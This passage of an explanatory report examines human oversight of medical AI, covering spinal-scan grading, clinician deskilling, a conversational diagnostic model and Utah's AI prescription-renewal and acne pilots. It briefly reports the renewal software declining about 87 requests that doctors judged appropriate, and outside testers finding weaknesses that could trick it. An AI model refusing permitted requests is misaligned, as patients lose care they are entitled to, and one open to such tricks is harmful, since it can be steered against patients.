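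The corrective reason for a human is therefore strong when the machine makes many errors that a person can see. With the Hong Kong model for bleeding in the brain, for example, the researchers could see most of the bleeds it had missed. They knew the bleeds were there, which a radiologist at night would not, but a reader who found even half of them would do a great deal of good. Missing a bleed is also much worse than a false alarm, so the reader could raise quite a few false alarms and still do more good than harm.

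The case for having a radiologist review each grade is weak for most of the grades in the spinal pathway. Spine AI nearly matches specialists, and the radiologist who reviews it usually works from the same images. General radiologists and trainees, who did much worse than specialists when working without the software, would probably make its grades worse if they overruled them freely. Clinicians can contribute in other ways that don't require approving 25 grades on every scan. A specialist may have more to add at the nerve openings, some of which the software fails to locate. Any radiologist can look for the tumours and fractures that it doesn't grade, and the surgeon can contribute the symptoms.

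A hospital that wants to keep such approval as a safeguard could measure whether it works. It could mix scans with known wrong grades into a radiologist's training sessions to estimate *c*, and have specialists judge a sample of real overrides to estimate *f*. This would take a lot of scans, because if the software is wrong only 1 percent of the time, a reviewer who helps and one who harms could differ by only a handful of overrides in a thousand.

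## Can one step be left to the machine when the steps around it are automated too?

If a hospital no longer has a radiologist approve spinal grades, it relies on the clinicians who see the patient before and after the scan. But software can now also take a patient's history, suggest a diagnosis and draft a treatment plan. Each of these products may look safe on its own because clinicians still do the other steps.

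### From one step to the next

Suppose a hospital reasons like this:

1. Software may take over a step if it does the step as well as a clinician, and the clinicians at the other steps would catch most of its dangerous mistakes.
2. Spinal grading meets this condition.
3. History-taking, diagnosis and treatment advice will each meet it too, as long as clinicians do the rest.
4. The clinicians who remain catch as many mistakes after software has taken over the neighbouring steps as all the clinicians caught before.
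5. So software may take over one step after another, until a clinician is left at only one of them.

A hospital can end up acting on the whole argument even if nobody defends all of it. It might buy a history-taking program one year and a treatment program three years later, and justify each purchase by pointing to the clinicians still in place.

The first premise summarizes the criteria for automating a single step. The second is doubtful for missed narrowings, since those patients may never reach a surgeon, and the third is a forecast that may well come true. The argument would fail even if the second and third were true, because the fourth is false. Clinicians catch mistakes partly by using information they or a colleague gathered without the software.

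Suppose a woman stops walking after 200 metres because she is out of breath. In the ordinary pathway, her family doctor and her surgeon can each ask why she stops. In an automated pathway, one program might take the history and record only "walks 200 metres", a second might grade her scan as severe, and a third might recommend surgery based on both. The surgeon would then see what look like three pieces of evidence that agree, but the recommendation adds no information to the history and the grade.

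### What independence is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much the clinician's independence from the machine could matter. Of 1,000 patients with a disease, the machine misses 50. The clinician at the end of the pathway catches 30 of those 50 when judging independently, but only 5 when relying on a history and summary from the same machine.

| Who checks | Misses caught | Patients still missed | Share of patients found |
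|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 50 | 95% |
| A clinician who judges independently | 30 | 20 | 98% |
| A clinician whose judgement the machine has shaped | 5 | 45 | 95.5% |

The two clinicians may be equally able and conscientious, and a workflow diagram would show both in the same place, but the second adds half a percentage point to what the machine achieves alone.

The real drop may be smaller. At the rates from the mammography eye-tracking experiment, 71 percent without the tool and 39 percent with it, about 15 and 30 patients, respectively, would remain undiagnosed here. But that tool only marked the images, and readers could still see the whole mammogram, whereas a surgeon can't see answers to questions the program never asked.

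Better software can make up for the loss. If the machine missed only 22 patients, the less independent clinician would leave 20 undiagnosed, as many as in the better arrangement. A hospital may therefore have good reason to automate the history too, but it has to measure the result again, because a catch rate from the years when doctors took the histories is weak evidence about the new arrangement.

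A surgeon can also recover some independence with little effort by asking the patient a few questions before opening the summary. Buying the programs from different makers might help too, though programs trained on similar data could miss the same patients.

### Whether the remaining clinician keeps the skill

A clinician with independent information still has to know what to do with it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera moves.

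Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies done *without* it in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, or 60 fewer patients in every 1,000 (confidence interval 16 to 105). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

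The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The doctors were also busier, and hurried doctors may find less. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with the software, against 795 in the first. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may have kept the skill but become used to waiting for the software's mark, in which case they might recover quickly. The study didn't follow them long enough to find out, and it didn't measure cancers or deaths.

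Later evidence is broader but less direct. The American radiologists who came to reject fewer of their software's blood clot alerts may have grown less vigilant, or they may have had good reason to trust it. Mitchell and colleagues collect studies that link long use of AI to weaker critical thinking and a reduced ability to spot abnormalities, but much of their evidence comes from office work and programming. In one case, experienced programmers treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

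They connect these findings to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. They add that training the next version on careless approvals could make it worse.

Trainees may be at greater risk than the Polish doctors, who had already learned to find adenomas unaided. A doctor who has always had the software might never learn to do so, and a before-and-after comparison would not show this.

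Losing a skill does little harm if better software is always available to do the job. Few people worry, for example, that doctors can no longer count blood cells quickly by eye. But the case for automating the spinal grade depends on the surgeon being able to look at the images and notice when something is wrong.

### A model that takes the history

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Google researchers in which software did most of a consultation and a doctor approved the result. The model interviewed simulated patients by text in 60 scenarios and was not allowed to give individual medical advice. It then drafted a summary, a diagnosis and a plan. A primary care physician later reviewed and edited the draft before deciding what to tell the patient.

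Two comparison groups, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and one of other physicians, took histories under the same rule and passed their drafts to a supervising physician. The model took better histories and made better proposals than either group, and the final decisions were better when physicians supervised the model. Supervising it took physicians less time than holding a whole consultation. The researchers acknowledge that the clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way, so the study probably underestimates their performance.

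The supervising physician, acting as a gate, can correct a poor inference from the interview but can't easily tell what another question would have revealed.

On average, though, the model may take a fuller history than a busy doctor does. In an earlier test of the same family of models, with 159 simulated consultations, raters judged the review of symptoms favourably in 88 percent of the model's cases and 35 percent of the physicians', according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). For the medical history, the figures were 85 and 50 percent. A surgeon who gets a fuller history may be better informed than before, even if the model took it. The loss of independence matters most for facts the model tends to miss, and simulated patients, like written cases, are a poor way to find out which facts those are.

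### Prescription renewals in Utah

Renewing a prescription involves several steps. Somebody has to ask how the patient is, check their other medicines and decide whether the drug still suits them. In Utah, software from the company Doctronic does all of this for about 190 common drugs. The state is temporarily relaxing its rules so that doctors can eventually stop approving each renewal.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains many safeguards for AI prescription renewals. Patients must prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle, and the software checks the prescription against an outside database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance,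 and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and refer it to one of the company's doctors. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

Doctors review less in each of three phases. They approve every renewal in the first, check a 10 percent sample in the second, and check random cases in the third, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At first the software could leave phase one after 250 prescriptions in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it now needs 250 within each group of drugs and the office's approval. Two drugs have also been removed from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

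Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor agreed with about 655 of these recommendations and asked for more information about the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in all but about 22 of the 720 cases. The software declined the other 280 requests, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in about 87 of them.

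These figures are encouraging, but Doctronic's own doctors made the judgements, using information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a new symptom, both doctors could wrongly agree with it. The American College of Physicians points out in a letter to the state's medical board that doctors sometimes notice a worsening condition when a patient requests a refill. To test whether the software misses such changes, the pilot would need some patients to see a clinician who takes a fresh history without the software's notes. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which could include this test.

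High agreement is also an awkward target. In Legion Health's sister pilot for psychiatric drugs, doctors must agree with the software more than 98 percent of the time over the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. But State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, says Doctronic's reviewers agree with the software about as often as they agree with each other. If two careful doctors agree on 91 percent of cases, software can't reach 98 percent unless the cases are easier or the reviewers defer to it. A hospital might therefore reach the target more easily if its reviewers were less independent.

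The company also has more to gain from correcting excessive caution in its software than from correcting wrongful approvals. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the software to approve more renewals where it has been overcautious. The state says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by referring fewer cases to doctors, but a company that wants to save doctors' time still has a reason to refer fewer.

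About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit to trick the software. The pilot was still in phase one after about seven months, so the results so far come from a period when a doctor had to approve every prescription renewal. The office gives the first term as October 2025 to October 2026, although the medical board dates the agreement to January 2026. Any extension requires a new decision by the office.

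### From renewals to first prescriptions

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It asked the state to suspend the pilot, but the state declined, KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports. The board and the state have since set up a joint working group. Federal law also restricts prescribing by software, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

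In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, health law professor Michelle Mello says most of the drugs are low-risk but warns of scope creep, in which one approval soon leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone first intended. Utah's slides ask the board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

Doctronic's proposal relied on a licensed clinician having already chosen each drug. In September 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot that goes further. Its software examines photographs of a patient's face and issues the *first* prescription for acne, as well as refills. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a doctor will approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software will prescribe by itself and a doctor will review the day's decisions afterwards. After that, doctors will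 check a weekly sample. In the state's account, which differs in places, two doctors approve each prescription in the first stage.

In the later stages, a patient could get both the first prescription and the refills before any clinician has looked at their case. Automating refills seemed safe because a doctor had already seen the patient, but that reason no longer applies.

The acne pilot is still defensible because mistakes are mild, visible and reversible, which would be equally true if no doctor were involved. The software can offer only creams and gels, and it must turn away children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. Patients can see whether their skin improves, and can ask for a free consultation with a doctor at any time. The same reasoning doesn't support a program that treats high blood pressure, because patients usually can't feel whether the treatment is working.

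Every prescription in these pilots carries a human physician's name and licence number, but in the later stages that physician may have approved only the rules the software follows. This could be fair if the physician can change the rules and has time to study the results. A physician who only supplies a name would be in the same position as the radiologist with four seconds per report. The companies must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves, so an injured patient should have someone to claim from.

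### The case for automating the whole pathway

So far, each step's safety has depended on people at other steps. The argument Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) make in their *JAMA* article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, doesn't rely on those people. They expect AI alone to beat doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, at five mental tasks: gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. Together, these tasks cover most of the spinal pathway.

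If they are right, the failure of the fourth premise hardly matters. In the illustrative example, the independent clinician left 20 patients undiagnosed. A fully automated pathway that missed 15 would be better for patients, even with nobody to catch its mistakes. Adding a clinician could make it worse, as the break-even calculation shows. Emanuel and colleagues expect the gap to widen because AI is improving while doctors who use it may lose their skills.

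Medical Economics summarises much of their evidence. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of them. A Microsoft system that ordered tests within a budget solved 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, at 19 percent lower cost, although the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. The article also cites research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to override an algorithm even when one knows it is more accurate. This tendency seems to be strongest among experts.

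The most relevant evidence may be a small 2023 trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care. This is a true control loop because each blood sugar measurement shows whether the last dose change worked. When feedback is this fast, software can correct many of its own mistakes. A missed stenosis produces no such signal, so the result doesn't carry over easily to diagnosis.

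According to Medical Economics, the article acknowledges that most of the other studies used simulated or written cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) concludes in an accompanying table that similar research shows rapid progress in reasoning but doesn't establish safety or effectiveness in real care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji also sees a reason for caution in medicine's decades of work on quality improvement. Through that work, hospitals have learned to measure patient outcomes as well as whether clinicians followed the right process, and naming the correct diagnosis is only part of that process.

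Results on the five separate tasks may also not predict how software performs on a complete pathway. Software that beats doctors at each task could still do badly when each program starts from the previous one's output, because an early error would affect everything that follows. It could also do better than the separate tests suggest, because a single system that keeps the patient's whole history avoids the loss of information when one clinician hands over to another. Only a trial of the complete pathway that follows patients long enough to find the misses can settle this. Utah's regulators list clinical trials as one possible basis for future rules. Another is to license software somewhat like a physician, with a supervised "digital residency".

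### The American Medical Association's reply

The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because it stresses that AI should assist doctors. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), AMA chief executive John Whyte asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. He also doubts that "simply performing a diagnostic test" amounts to practising medicine, which he calls an art. A new AMA framework lists human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology as physicians' lasting responsibilities.

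The chest pain example is less decisive than it sounds. Somebody has to attach the electrodes and give the drugs, and most patients would want a person beside them. But if software missed fewer heart attacks than doctors do, many would presumably want it to read the tracing and choose the treatment. Whyte's stronger point is that medicine includes more than the five tasks. That point is compatible with everything the *JAMA* article says about accuracy, and it doesn't show that a doctor should perform or check those tasks.

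In a survey by Sermo, a network for physicians, 99 percent of respondents said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none thought AI should manage routine decisions without oversight, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. Doctors know a lot about what can go wrong in a clinic, but the survey asked them about their own authority. Two of the *JAMA* article's authors similarly have a commercial interest in its conclusion, and neither fact shows who is right.

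### If the machine were more accurate at everything

If trials showed that an automated pathway diagnoses and treats patients better than any arrangement that includes a clinician, the corrective role would almost disappear for those tasks. Several other roles would remain, but not all of them require a doctor.

epocrates notes that physical procedures keep clinicians involved whatever happens to diagnosis, and current robots can't perform spine surgery by themselves. Comforting patients also takes a person, though perhaps not a specialist. Prasad, commenting on the article, asks how much of their week oncologists spend on long end-of-life conversations, and whether a nurse, a general doctor or a medical student could have them instead.

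Somebody would still have to find out what the patient wants. The carer couldn't work out from more accurate forecasts how to weigh trouble walking against weeks in bed. A nurse who knew the forecast could have that conversation, provided the nurse had the authority to change the plan. Whoever answers for the decision afterwards needs more medical knowledge, because they must be able to investigate and explain what went wrong.

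Supervising the system may be the hardest role to preserve. An auditor who rereads scans must be able to read them without the software, and so must anyone who takes over when it fails, but automation may erode that skill. Checking patients' later outcomes would help catch errors, but it is slow and misses those that nobody connects to the scan. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate people through oversight work and preserve their professional skills.

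The random audit of 5 percent of Singapore's spinal scans could serve both purposes. If ten radiologists shared the audit, each would read about 335 scans a year unaided, or more than one per working day. Nobody has shown whether that is enough to maintain a radiologist's skills or to train a new radiologist.
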